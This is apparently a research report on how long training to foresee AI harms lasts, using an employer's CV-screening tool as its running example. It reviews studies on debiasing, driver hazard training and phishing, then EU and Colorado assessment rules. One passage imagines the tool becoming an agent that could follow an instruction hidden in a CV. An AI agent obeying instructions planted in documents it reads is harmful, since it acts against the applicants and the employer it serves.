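No experiment on AI harms has run long enough to show whether a course taken in March would still help the head of personnel revise her list of harms in November, after the vendor has updated the CV tool. Participants in the Farsight experiment wrote their final lists within minutes of practising, and Aydin tested people straight after the three-minute lesson. Feffer and colleagues gave students in the AI Incident Database class up to three days to complete the final questionnaire, which asked about their perceptions. Nahar and colleagues waited longest, following up two months after the sticky stories experiment, but they asked participants what they had changed and did not test them again.

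The evidence on retention therefore comes from other fields and applies to the employer only by analogy. Researchers have retested people on biased reasoning, road hazards and suspicious emails after delays of about a week to 16 months.

### One session on biased reasoning

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single session could reduce common errors of judgement, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In two experiments, they randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a half-hour video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video defined three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour, then received feedback on how biased their decisions had been and worked through practice problems.

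Participants took one version of a test before the session, another straight after it and a third online, 8 or 12 weeks later.

| Training | Delay | Reduction in bias straight after | Reduction in bias after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 8 weeks | 46% | 35% |
| Experiment 1, video | 8 weeks | 19% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, game | 12 weeks | 32% | 24% |
| Experiment 2, video | 12 weeks | 26% | 19% |

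On the delayed test, three of the four groups kept about three quarters of their initial gain, and the fourth kept all of it. These figures may overstate the lasting effect of the training. The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from taking similar tests three times. About a fifth of the people who finished the first session skipped the delayed test, although it paid $30, and they may have remembered less than those who took it.

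Some gains faded much faster than the average. The second video covered projection, the assumption that other people think and feel as we do. Its effect on projection fell from 0.49 to 0.14 over 12 weeks, on a scale where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.2 as small. This drop is discouraging for the employer, because a manager who assumes that applicants see things as she does will miss some of the harm to them.

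People also forgot what they had learned about the biases faster than they returned to biased answers. In the first experiment, the video group's score for recognising and telling apart the biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, then fell to 51 after eight weeks. The group had lost more than half of that gain, but its bias stayed as low as it had been straight after the video. The game group scored only 59 straight after training, but its bias had fallen far more than the video group's. An employer that compared two courses by a quiz on definitions could therefore choose the one that reduces bias less.

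The test covered six types of problem that bring out confirmation bias, but the game taught only three. Eight weeks later, players also still did better on the untaught types than they had before training, so they had learned more than the answers to particular puzzles.

### An unannounced test

Participants in those experiments knew that researchers were testing their judgement, which reminded them to watch for bias. A head of personnel gets no such reminder at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed the reminder by testing business students in an ordinary class that seemed unconnected to the training.

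The students, at HEC Paris, played the game from the first experiment at a time they chose. In the class, each acted as the leader of a racing team and decided whether to race or withdraw. The story and the prize money favoured racing. Students had to compare two graphs, drawn to different scales, to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

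In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the training game chose to race, the worse option, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. Trained students were therefore 19% less likely to choose to race, which matches the figure in the journal's abstract. The figure in another copy of the paper is 29%, which doesn't fit the two percentages.

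Because students picked their own dates, better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues found the same effect after accounting for grades and test scores, and also among the 50 students who played within a day before or after the case. This makes that explanation less likely, though random assignment would have been more convincing.

The evidence on retention is weaker. Of the students who had played up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played 43 to 52 days before. The difference was not significant, and Sellier and colleagues conclude that the effect had not weakened. But the second group had only 57 students, and the nine-point gap between them and the untrained students could also be due to chance. The study is fairly good evidence that training carries over to an unfamiliar problem within a couple of weeks,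 but it doesn't show whether the effect lasts seven weeks.

Students' written reasons are more relevant to foreseeing harms. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). Similar training might make the head of personnel less inclined to defend the CV tool but not help her name more harms.

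Longer training may have longer-lasting effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, 2026) found that a college class in critical thinking produced large reductions in bias that lasted at least 16 months. But few employers could have a manager take a college course before approving a piece of software.

### New drivers, months later

Learning to anticipate road hazards is closer to the employer's task, because drivers have to think of dangers they can't yet see, such as a pedestrian hidden by a hedge. One programme, Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), shows learners photographs taken from the driver's seat. They click where they would look, then find out whether they have found the hazard.

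*Long-Term Effects of Hazard Anticipation Training on Novice Drivers* (Taylor, Masserang and colleagues, 2011) tested new drivers on real roads. Straight after training, the RAPT group anticipated 65.8% of the hazards and the control group 47.3%. Six months or more later, the figures were 61.9% and 37.7%. The trained drivers' score fell by only about four percentage points, and their lead grew because the control group's score fell further. Months of practice are unlikely to make new drivers worse, so the second test may have been harder. If so, the trained drivers retained more than their scores suggest.

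In a much larger recent trial in Washington State, researchers randomly assigned 1,512 teenage learners to hazard training or a control group, then tested them on curves, junctions and the risk of hitting the car in front (National Academies, *Predicting High-Risk Drivers*, 2025).

| Average test score | Before training | Straight after | About 65 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group | 39% | 63% | 58% |
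| Control group | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| Difference (points) | 1 | 24 | 15 |

The trained group's own scores suggest that it kept nearly four fifths of its gain. But the control group also improved, perhaps through ordinary driving lessons or familiarity with the test, and the trained group's lead shrank by more than a third. Researchers who have no untrained group, such as Morewedge and colleagues, can report only how much of its own gain the trained group kept, which is the more flattering figure.

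Both figures are uncertain because only 210 learners had taken the last test, compared with 1,437 who took the first. Learners could take the last test only after finishing their driving course, so some may not have reached it when the researchers analysed the results. The 210 who had taken it may have been quicker or keener than the rest.

An online course for drivers gave similar results over about ten weeks. Horswill reports in *Further down the road* that trained drivers outscored a control group at both follow-ups, and that their scores did not decline significantly from the first to the second. The course also did not make drivers more confident. This is reassuring because a driver who feels safer may take more risks. Similarly, a manager who feels sure of her list of harms may stop looking for others.

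### Better scores and real crashes

These tests measure whether people still have a skill, but not whether it prevents harm. The largest study to examine that, Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, enrolled 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 at six California licensing offices just after they passed their road test. Each office alternated weekly between giving new drivers RAPT, which includes about eight minutes of training, and giving them only the test that comes before the training. The researchers then followed all the drivers' crash records for a year.

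Trained drivers found an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards before training and 6.8 after. Some of this gain probably came from memory, because the same nine scenes appeared in both tests and in the training. Over the following year, trained and untrained drivers did not differ significantly in crashes overall, traffic violations or time to first crash.

The results for men and women differed, however. Trained men had a crash rate 23.7% lower than untrained men, a statistically significant difference. Trained women had a rate 10.7% higher than untrained women, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the sexes, so the difference did not come from searching the data for a favourable result. Even so, a benefit that appears in only half the sample needs confirming, and the Delaware Department of Education (2026) has called for a replication to find out why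 crashes did not fall among young women.

Unequal learning does not seem to be the reason, because men and women each found about 4.8 more hazards after training than before. Individual drivers' scores also did not predict their crashes. Similarly, everyone who took a course on AI harms could list more harms afterward, yet the course might prevent harm in only some workplaces, or in none.

A Dutch study shows a clearer split between supervised and unsupervised performance. *Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) compared learners who had taken about four hours of hazard training on a simulator with learners whose simulators did not offer it. The data covered 2,372 drivers over 15 years. Trained learners looked in the right places more often, needed fewer lessons on the road and were more likely to pass their driving test first time. But once they drove alone, they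 reported about as many violations, errors and accidents as the others.

The groups were not randomly assigned, and the drivers' own reports may be unreliable. But the lead author works for the company that makes the simulator, which stood to gain from a lasting benefit. Kuipers and colleagues had expected a similar result. They distinguish the skill of spotting a hazard, which people can learn in lessons, from the general habit of leaving a margin for safety, which depends more on emotion and motivation. Similarly, a head of personnel could know how a CV tool harms people with career gaps and still approve it because she has forty vacancies to fill.

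The Washington trial also tracked driving through a phone app, with mixed results. Distraction increased in both groups, but the increase was smaller among trained learners by about 17 events per 100 miles. Speeding fell in both groups, but the decrease was also smaller among trained learners, by about two events per 100 miles.

### Training at work

Office staff have less chance to practise than drivers do, and more reasons to put the task off. In the most encouraging workplace study, *The Battle for New York*, Stevens and colleagues (2018) taught a form of threat modelling to 25 people who defend New York City's computer systems. Thirty days later, 20 of them were regularly using it in their work without further prompting. After 120 days, safeguards that participants had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts, and led to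 fixes for weaknesses in three public-facing servers.

The study had no control group, so the city's staff might have made some of these improvements anyway. The participants were also security professionals whose job was to find threats, whereas the head of personnel assesses AI systems on top of her other work. The results after 120 days don't measure memory, because a stricter login rule keeps protecting an account even if the person who proposed it has forgotten the course. So the employer has good reason to turn new entries on a list into safeguards within days of a course, while people still remember why they matter.

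Training against phishing, in which attackers use deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant harmful software, has been much less successful. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large US health system over eight months. They randomly assigned employees either to an untrained group or to one of several groups that could be shown a lesson on the spot when they fell for a simulation. On average, the trained groups' failure rate in later simulations was less than two percentage points below the untrained group's. Most people spent very little time on the lessons.

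The employees also took a yearly security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and whether they failed. If the course had worked but people then forgot it, those who had taken it recently should have done better. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the course had produced little improvement to forget, so repeating it more often would probably not have helped much.

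Reinheimer and colleagues (2020) studied 409 employees of a German public body in *An Investigation of Phishing Awareness and Education over Time*. Employees were better at telling phishing from genuine emails straight after a training programme and four months later. After six months, the improvement was no longer significant. Of the four kinds of reminder the researchers compared, videos and interactive examples worked best, and their effect lasted at least another six months.

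The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. The German employees knew they were supposed to judge emails, while the American employees were doing their jobs. If so, people can keep a skill for months but seldom use it.

### Forgetting, disuse and obsolescence

A gain can disappear in three ways, and each calls for a different test.

**Forgetting** means losing a skill that the training taught. For example, a head of personnel might learn in March to ask who could be hurt even when a tool works correctly, but go back to listing software faults by November. A delayed test on an unfamiliar system would detect this, provided an untrained group took it too.

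**Disuse** means that a trained manager can still foresee harms but doesn't do so. For example, when the vendor's update arrives in a busy week, she copies her old list of harms into the new form. A delayed test would miss the problem because taking it would prompt her to think about harms. To detect disuse, researchers would have to observe a real or realistic decision without announcing it as a test, as Sellier and colleagues did. They could, for example, compare the assessments that trained and untrained managers file as part of their normal work.

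**Obsolescence** means that she remembers the course and applies it, but the systems have changed. Suppose the vendor's update turns the CV tool into an agent that writes to applicants, arranges interviews and rejects people without a recruiter's involvement. The agent could promise an applicant a salary the employer won't pay, or follow an instruction hidden in a CV. A course about scoring tools might not have covered either risk, and she could still get full marks if researchers retested her on the March material.

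The data behind *RiskLens* show how quickly the mix of AI products can change. The researchers gathered AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products, and had GPT-4o sort them by technology. Autonomous agents made up 1.0% of the 9,688 products from May 2023 to October 2024, and 18.0% of the 755 from November 2024 to June 2026. Between the two periods, the share of products based on fixed rules fell from 24.7% to 4.0%. A trainer who picked 100 teaching examples at random from the earlier group would have expected to include about one agent.

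These shares describe what companies launched rather than what employers use, and most employers probably keep older systems for years. The second collection is also much smaller, and GPT-4o may have applied the label "agent" more readily once companies began to advertise their products as agents. The change is still large enough to matter when planning a course.

Some of what people learn should outlast the examples used to teach it. The questions of who will be affected and what happens if recruiters trust the output too much apply as much to an agent as to a scoring tool. The *RiskLens* matching system, built on the earlier products, also still found relevant incidents for the later ones. Knowledge of particular faults probably goes out of date fastest, so a course that spends most of its time on them may need rewriting every year.

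### Refreshers and aids at the moment of use

An employer can repeat some of the training or give people an aid to use during the assessment. The German phishing study suggests that refreshers counter forgetting, and Horswill proposes them as a way to extend the benefits of training for drivers. Refreshers keep the training from becoming outdated only if someone updates the content, and they do little for a manager who remembers the course but has no time to apply it.

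An aid reduces the need to remember. The building crews with the magnetic board, for instance, did not have to recall the energy sources weeks later. One update to an aid also reaches everyone who uses it, whereas updating what a course taught means bringing people back to the classroom. *RiskLens* adds new products and incidents each month.

However, an aid helps only if people open it and take it seriously. One data scientist whom Nahar and colleagues observed skipped whole sections of a template, and many employees of the US health system ignored the lessons they were shown. An aid can also narrow users' attention to whatever its author included, as the car diagrams with missing branches did. A manager who has relied on a list for a year might be worse at thinking without it than one who never had it, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI harms.

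The employer could sensibly use both approaches, at different points. It could attach a one-page set of questions to the form used to approve any change to the CV tool, though the head of personnel would still write her own list first. It could then give a short refresher with new cases whenever the vendor added a new kind of function, such as the ability to contact applicants. The help would then come when new harms are likely, whereas a yearly course could fall eleven months after an important update.

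No study has compared these options for AI harms. An experiment could randomly assign trained managers to a refresher, an aid, both or neither, then have them assess an unfamiliar system six months later. Half of those given the aid would do the assessment without it, to test whether they had kept any skill themselves.

### How far the results extend to AI harms

The evidence is strongest for gains lasting two to three months. Over that time, people in the studies of bias and driving kept most of their gain on tests that told them what to look for. Results at six months are mixed. New drivers still anticipated more hazards on the road, but the German employees' improvement was no longer significant. The findings beyond six months concern crashes or a much longer course.

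Gains in foreseeing AI harms could well fade sooner than gains from training on driving hazards, bias or phishing. A new driver practises spotting hazards on every trip, while the head of personnel may assess a system only twice a year. The tests of bias and phishing also gave people a problem or an email to judge, whereas she has to think of the harms herself. However, she can keep the list of harms she made in March, so she does not have to remember them.

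An employer that has to choose an interval now could reasonably rely on a brief course for up to three months without a reminder. This limit is a judgement drawn from other fields, and it applies only if the course worked and the system has not changed. By November, eight months after the course, the head of personnel would be well past it. A new version of the tool would be a reason to refresh her training even if she had taken the course the week before.

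Testing directly how long the gains last would not be difficult. Researchers could repeat the Farsight experiment with managers and invite them back after three and eight months. Each time, the managers would list the harms of a system they had not seen before, and one of the two systems would be an agent. An untrained group would do the same tasks at the same times. Getting people to return would be the hardest part, so the researchers would need to pay them well for the last session and report how those who dropped out had scored in the first.

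## What deployers must assess and where training fits

The AI Act already requires an EU employer with a CV tool to help its staff understand AI, but it may never require the employer to write down whom the tool could harm. The two duties are in separate articles, and the EU amended both articles in July 2026.

### AI literacy and impact assessments in the EU

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and at first required deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed this requirement from 27 July 2026. Deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must consider what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According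 to the regulation's preamble, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

This duty applies to the 200-person employer today. It gives the employer a reason to run a course but sets no standard for the result, so a course that left the head of personnel no better at foreseeing harm could still count as a measure under it.

Article 27 requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six elements, shown here with invented entries for the CV tool.

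| Required element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The tool scores every CV, and a recruiter reads the top scorers |
| How long and how often | For every vacancy, for two years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including parents returning to work |
| The specific risks of harm to them | A qualified applicant with a career gap gets no interview |
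| Human oversight | A recruiter reads a sample of rejected CVs each month |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs | Stop the scoring, and let applicants complain |

The deployer must update the assessment when any element changes and send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. Since the Omnibus, the deployer can reuse or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire to simplify the task.

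The six elements include the risks of harm, but they do not require a numerical probability for each risk or a decision on whether to use the system. A deployer could complete all six carefully and still use a tool it expects to treat people unfairly, although discrimination law might prevent this.

Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, but an ordinary private employer does not have to do this assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services, so a private hospital that bought the same CV tool would probably have to do the assessment.

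The Omnibus also postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An update that let the CV tool reject people by itself, instead of only scoring them, would probably count as a significant change.

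### Colorado's new law and the NIST framework

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers to complete an impact assessment every year and given them a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. But Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

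The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, people can ask for the personal data such a tool used and have factual errors corrected. If the decision goes against them, they must receive certain information and can request a meaningful human review. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to write the detailed disclosure rules.

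The old law relied on deployers to foresee harm, but the new one relies much more on the people affected to notice it. If the new law applied to the CV tool, an applicant whose career gap the tool had misread could have the mistake corrected. But if the tool had read the gap accurately and marked her down for it, she could only ask someone to reconsider.

An organisation can also adopt a voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations using the framework should specify a system's purpose, requirements and stakeholders, and the features of the setting that will matter. The framework also provides for "use-case profiles", which adapt the guidance to sectors such as finance and healthcare. However, Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could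 misuse their systems. Untrained people in the Waso survey had the same gap.

ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers more detailed help with Article 27. It takes deployers through an assessment in five phases and includes a questionnaire. It is mainly for public bodies, but any deployer can use it.

### How organisations assess AI now

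There are no mandatory Article 27 assessments to audit yet. The closest field evidence comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that none of the providers or deployers it covered assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some of the work was informal. Staff at one recruitment AI company met quarterly to discuss the assumptions behind their test data, and regarded this as risk management even though they didn't call it that.

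These are the interviewees' own accounts from before the new duties applied, and a few dozen interviews cannot show how common a practice is. But the interviewees had more reason to exaggerate their care than to hide it, so the finding that structured assessments were lacking is fairly convincing.

FRA also compared the rights interviewees raised with the rights its own researchers thought each kind of system could affect. The counts below come from FRA's summary tables.

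| Area | Rights raised by providers and deployers | Further rights raised by experts | Further rights added by FRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Education | 8 | None listed | 1 |
| Employment | 6 | None listed | 6 |
| Law enforcement | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Public benefits | 9 | None listed | 4 |

In employment, providers and deployers together raised six of the 12 rights. Nobody mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation and engage in work, although it seems obviously relevant to software that decides who gets an interview.

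This is direct evidence about breadth, but the counts probably exaggerate how much harm people missed. For example, FRA lists the rights of older people as unmentioned by one deployer of recruitment AI, although that deployer talked about age bias without naming the legal right. The full lists are also FRA's judgement of what could happen, not a record of harms that occurred.

### Whether assessments change decisions

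No study appears to have counted how often an AI impact assessment changes a deployer's decision. FRA's interviews include examples of assessments that led to changes and others that did not. One organisation had checked its recruitment AI for gender and age bias. A respondent said the checks had raised awareness but had not led to new processes, measures or policies.

A deployer in education got further. It realised that software for assessing reading might underrate children who speak another language at home, because they might not know some of the words and references. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let schools register which pupils were second-language learners. The request was specific enough for the provider to act on, which may have helped.

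An assessment can also reassure people too much. The deployer of a system that assesses prisoners' risk of violence or reoffending said two audits had found no bias in it, but an expert told FRA that it appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. FRA does not settle which view is right, but the disagreement shows why a deployer needs to know which groups an audit compared.

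Deployers often relied on human oversight to prevent harm. This works only if the overseer sees the system's mistakes and has the time and knowledge to recognise them. Recruiters who read only high-scoring CVs, for example, do not see the CVs that the system wrongly scored low.

### What only the vendor knows

The vendor holds much of the information the head of personnel needs, including how the tool weighs a career gap and which groups it was tested on. Public documentation of AI models suggests that she may have trouble getting it. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated the risk text of another card word for word. The whole collection contained 2,672 distinct risk sections.

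These cards describe models that developers share online. A commercial vendor may have better records, but it may refuse to show them. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers how accurate a system is, how it performs for particular groups and how foreseeable misuse could put rights at risk, but the Omnibus postponed that rule to December 2027 as well. Until then, the employer's best chance of getting this information is to ask for it before signing the contract.

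One provider told FRA that it had not developed internal guidelines on fundamental rights because too few of its customers had shown interest in the subject. Asking providers about these rights could therefore help other customers too. A trained head of personnel might at least know to request separate results for people with career gaps.

Rao and colleagues also tested whether better documents help. Their system draws on existing model cards and 649 recorded incidents to write a report that describes a model's risks in particular uses and suggests safeguards. In their final study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for tasks in the media industry. Participants explained their choices better and decided more cautiously with these reports than with ordinary model cards.

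This is direct evidence that giving people information, without a course, can improve how they reason about an AI system. It does not show that participants chose the less harmful model, or that they could have thought of the risks themselves.

### The assessment, step by step

The table divides the head of personnel's task into six steps and gives the best-supported help for each.

| Step | Help with some evidence | Kind of evidence |
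|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | None tested separately | None |
| List affected people | Practice with Farsight; Empathy Mapping | Direct, small studies |
| List harms | Practice with Farsight; separate lists from several people | Direct for the number of harms or topics, not for accuracy |
| Rate the harms | An hour's training in forecasting | Analogy, large randomised experiment |
| Decide | Fuller risk reports | Direct for people's reasoning, not for results |
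| Monitor | None tested | None |

**Describing the use** depends mostly on facts. The official procedure may require recruiters to consider every applicant, while in a busy week they read ten CVs and stop. A course can teach the head of personnel to ask recruiters what they really do, but it cannot supply the answer. If her description is wrong, even a skilled assessor will look for harms in a process that recruiters don't follow.

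**Listing affected people** seems to benefit most from brief practice, because the Farsight participants began to think about who could get hurt instead of starting with technical faults. But practice does not give assessors the experience of being rejected by software. An assessor may remember to include people with disabilities and still not know that the application form times out before some of them can finish it.

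**Listing harms** is the step that most of the experiments tested. The biggest limit on training here is that some faults can be found only by testing. Nobody can work out from a sales brochure that the tool gives low scores to degrees from particular countries.

**Rating the harms** requires sound judgement and a starting figure for how often they occur. If the vendor has no figures and the employer has never used such a tool, a good forecaster can avoid false certainty but can't do much better than a rough guess. Even with data, the rating depends on the measure. A deployer of recruitment AI told FRA that choosing ten different bias metrics could give "10 different stories". The employer should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results.

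**Deciding** depends mainly on authority and incentives. In Johnson and Heidari's class, more students proposed specific remedies after filling in a template, but none of them was under pressure to fill forty vacancies. The head of personnel may not be able to cancel a contract that her director signed. A rule agreed in advance would help more than another hour of training. For example, the employer could commit to stop using the scores if qualified applicants with career gaps pass the filter at a rate ten percentage points below everyone else's.

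**Monitoring** depends on feedback. An organisation using AI to find security-related information in asylum interviews told FRA that it sent reports to the security authorities and heard nothing more. Even well-trained staff cannot learn from mistakes that nobody tells them about. The employer has more control because it can keep rejected CVs, within the limits of data protection law, and review them later.

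### Estimating what two lists have missed

The employer can roughly check whether a list of harms is complete by asking two people to write lists separately and counting the harms that appear on both. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back. The share of marked fish in a later catch indicates what share of the whole population they marked.

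Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. The head of personnel lists 12 harms and a recruiter lists 10, with 6 harms in common. The head of personnel has therefore named 60% of the harms on the recruiter's list. If she has also named 60% of all the harms there are, the total is:

12 ÷ 0.6 = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, the two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different harms. The estimate suggests that about four are missing.

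Four missing harms is probably too low an estimate, because the calculation assumes that each person is equally likely to name any harm, whether or not the other has named it. These two work in the same office, and neither has ever lost a job to the tool, so they may miss the same harms. Suppose the true total is 30, and 10 of those harms depend on details of the vendor's model that neither can see. Their lists and the estimated total of 20 could stay the same, but 14 harms would be missing instead of four.

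Training can make the estimate worse. If both people take the same course or use the same checklist, they will tend to name the same harms. With eight harms in common instead of six, the estimated total falls from 20 to 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The combined list shrinks from 16 harms to 14, yet it looks almost complete because the estimated total is only 15.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate, because an imaginary harm on one list is unlikely to appear on the other. If two of the head of personnel's unmatched entries are not real harms, removing them reduces the estimate from 20 to about 17. Like recall and precision, the estimate depends on what counts as a match.

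With lists this short, the estimate is best used as a warning. If two careful people name almost none of the same harms, they have probably missed many others. Naming nearly all the same harms doesn't show that their lists are complete, because they may think alike. If the second assessor were a recently rejected applicant, she might notice such different things that the estimate would be too high, but that is safer than an estimate that is too low.

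### The case for training staff

Someone inside the organisation has to know enough to start an assessment, question the vendor and recognise when to call in a specialist. Staff can also reuse what they learn. Forty hours of training is a lot for one CV tool, but it works out to two hours per system for an organisation that assesses twenty, provided it assesses them before the skill fades or pays for refreshers.

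Several people in education also told FRA that they needed training to assess risks to fundamental rights, and one said that the task could be daunting without the right skills. They and others wanted the training to be practical. One asylum official dismissed general advice such as "confirmation bias is bad", saying "That doesn't help me at all". A course for the employer should therefore have staff work through a real CV tool instead of spending the morning on definitions.

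Nobody has shown that brief training makes people's predictions of AI harms more accurate. Training may have little effect where staff skip the assessment form, as some did in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed.

### Other uses for the same hours

A half-day course for ten people takes 40 hours of staff time. Deployers could use that time in four other ways, listed below. No study has compared these with training, so the choice depends on what each can reveal.

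**Consulting affected people.** The employer could interview 20 recent applicants, spending two hours on each, including the arrangements. FRA held a focus group and interviews with six jobseekers. Like the companies, most of the jobseekers worried that AI could reinforce bias, but they also stressed that applicants should know what role AI plays. Among the organisations FRA interviewed about recruitment, only one deployer touched on applicants' right to challenge a decision, by mentioning a complaints procedure.

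Six people are far too few to represent jobseekers, and they answered different questions than the companies did. Consultation also misses some harms. Applicants can't see how the tool scores them, and the employer's list won't include people who never applied because they expected a rejection. Interviewers would have to make clear that criticism would not harm anyone's chances of a job.

**Specialist review.** An outside specialist is more likely to know how similar tools have failed, but the specialist's independence also matters. FRA asked experts about a police system that flags possibly false reports of crime. One who had helped develop it thought the risks to fundamental rights were very limited. Two other experts pointed out that it could disadvantage people with limited language skills, such as tourists and immigrants. An employer should be wary of a review by someone the vendor recommends.

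Specialists miss things too. In FRA's law enforcement interviews, not even the experts mentioned the presumption of innocence. A few hours of a specialist's time would probably be best spent adding to a list of possible harms that staff or an AI system has already drafted.

The employer could pilot the tool on last year's applications without letting the results affect anyone. At six minutes per CV, a recruiter could read 400 of the rejected ones in 40 hours. If 2% of the tool's rejections are wrong, the recruiter should find about eight good applicants, and the chance of finding none is well below 1%. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance of finding none is about one in seven. These figures assume that the recruiter recognises every good applicant. The check would be fairer if the recruiter also read some CVs that the tool had passed, without being told which they were.

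A pilot can reveal harms that people might miss even after forecasting practice, and show how large they are. But the employer still needs some idea of what could go wrong to decide which groups to compare. A new Article 4a of the AI Act lets deployers process data on sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias, under strict safeguards. A pilot on old applications will also miss harms that appear only once people change their behaviour, such as when recruiters gradually stop questioning the scores.

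**Incident monitoring.** Spread over a year, 40 hours is about 45 minutes a week, which someone could spend reading complaints, checking a few rejected CVs and recording changes to the software. This is the only one of the four that can catch slow harms and faults introduced by an update. However, it catches a harm only after some people have suffered it, and a complaints procedure reaches only people who know they have something to complain about. A member of the public in Spain asked FRA about an AI system used by the police, "how am I going to know how to complain?"

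A half-day course for ten people looks like poor value for an employer with one CV tool. The employer could instead give two or three people an hour of practice on a similar tool and have them write separate lists of possible harms. It could then use most of the remaining time for the pilot and for talking to rejected applicants, and keep a few hours for checks after launch. A public body that approves a new system every month has a much stronger case for training, because the same staff will use the skill repeatedly and will soon be legally required to complete assessments.
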